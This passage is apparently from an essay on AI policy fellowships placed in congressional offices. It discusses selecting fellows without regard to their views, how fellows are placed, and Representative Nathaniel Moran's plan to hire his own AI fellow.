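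A fellowship could do this by giving every fellow the same bill and two opposing analyses of it. Dana would write a memo on the bill from Marcus's point of view, Marcus would write one from hers, and each would grade the other's memo for accuracy. No trial has shown that this changes what fellows do later, but Dana would at least know the best argument against her advice before she advised a senator.

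It is hard to select applicants without regard to their views. An essay on the AI problem they think most important, for example, reveals their framing to whoever grades it. A program could instead assign each applicant a position at random and grade how well they argue for it. In the hypothetical fellowship described earlier, 40 percent of applicants and 70 percent of those admitted held the catastrophic-risk framing. If ability were unrelated to framing, blind grading would lower the share among those admitted to about 40 percent.

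Selecting applicants without considering their views reproduces the mix of views among the people who apply, so it cannot correct an imbalance in the applicant pool. A program that wanted to supply whichever framing government lacked would have to ask about applicants' views, and applicants would soon learn what to say. Wider recruitment avoids this problem. Applications to MATS, a research training program, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. A program with that many good applicants can advertise where few people have heard of AI safety and still fill every place.

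Placement may have the most effect on the range of views inside an office, but it is the part programs control least. Programs could encourage fellows to interview with at least one office whose views differ from their own. Many offices would reasonably decline to take such fellows, since senators are entitled to staff who share their aims.

### Representative Moran's AI fellow

Congress could also pay for its own experts. In October 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced that he would hire an AI fellow for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin reports that this appears to be the only case of a House member directly recruiting someone to work only on AI. Moran said that in other offices, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects.

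The arrangement removes the objection that an outside donor pays the adviser, and voters can hold Moran responsible for whom he hires and what the fellow does.

It is less clear that the fellow would widen the range of views in Moran's office. Moran had already introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had co-sponsored another requiring them to keep the ability to shut down their models. He wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. A member who hires his own adviser will naturally choose one who helps with his existing goals. The fellow could agree with everyone in the office and still widen the range of views among House Republicans, few of whom talk about these risks.

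The fellow's reach will also be limited because Moran does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills. Committee staff usually supply the House's technical knowledge by briefing members' offices, and the majority party hires most of those staff. When the House changes hands, the new majority can replace many of the chamber's few AI experts at once. Fellowships that place people with both parties reduce the effect of that turnover a little, and it would also help if more members hired as Moran has.

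Irwin says others are likely to follow him. Salaries will be a problem, because a House office has a fixed budget and AI companies pay far more. Many of the applicants will probably be former policy fellows, since few other people have worked on both AI and legislation.
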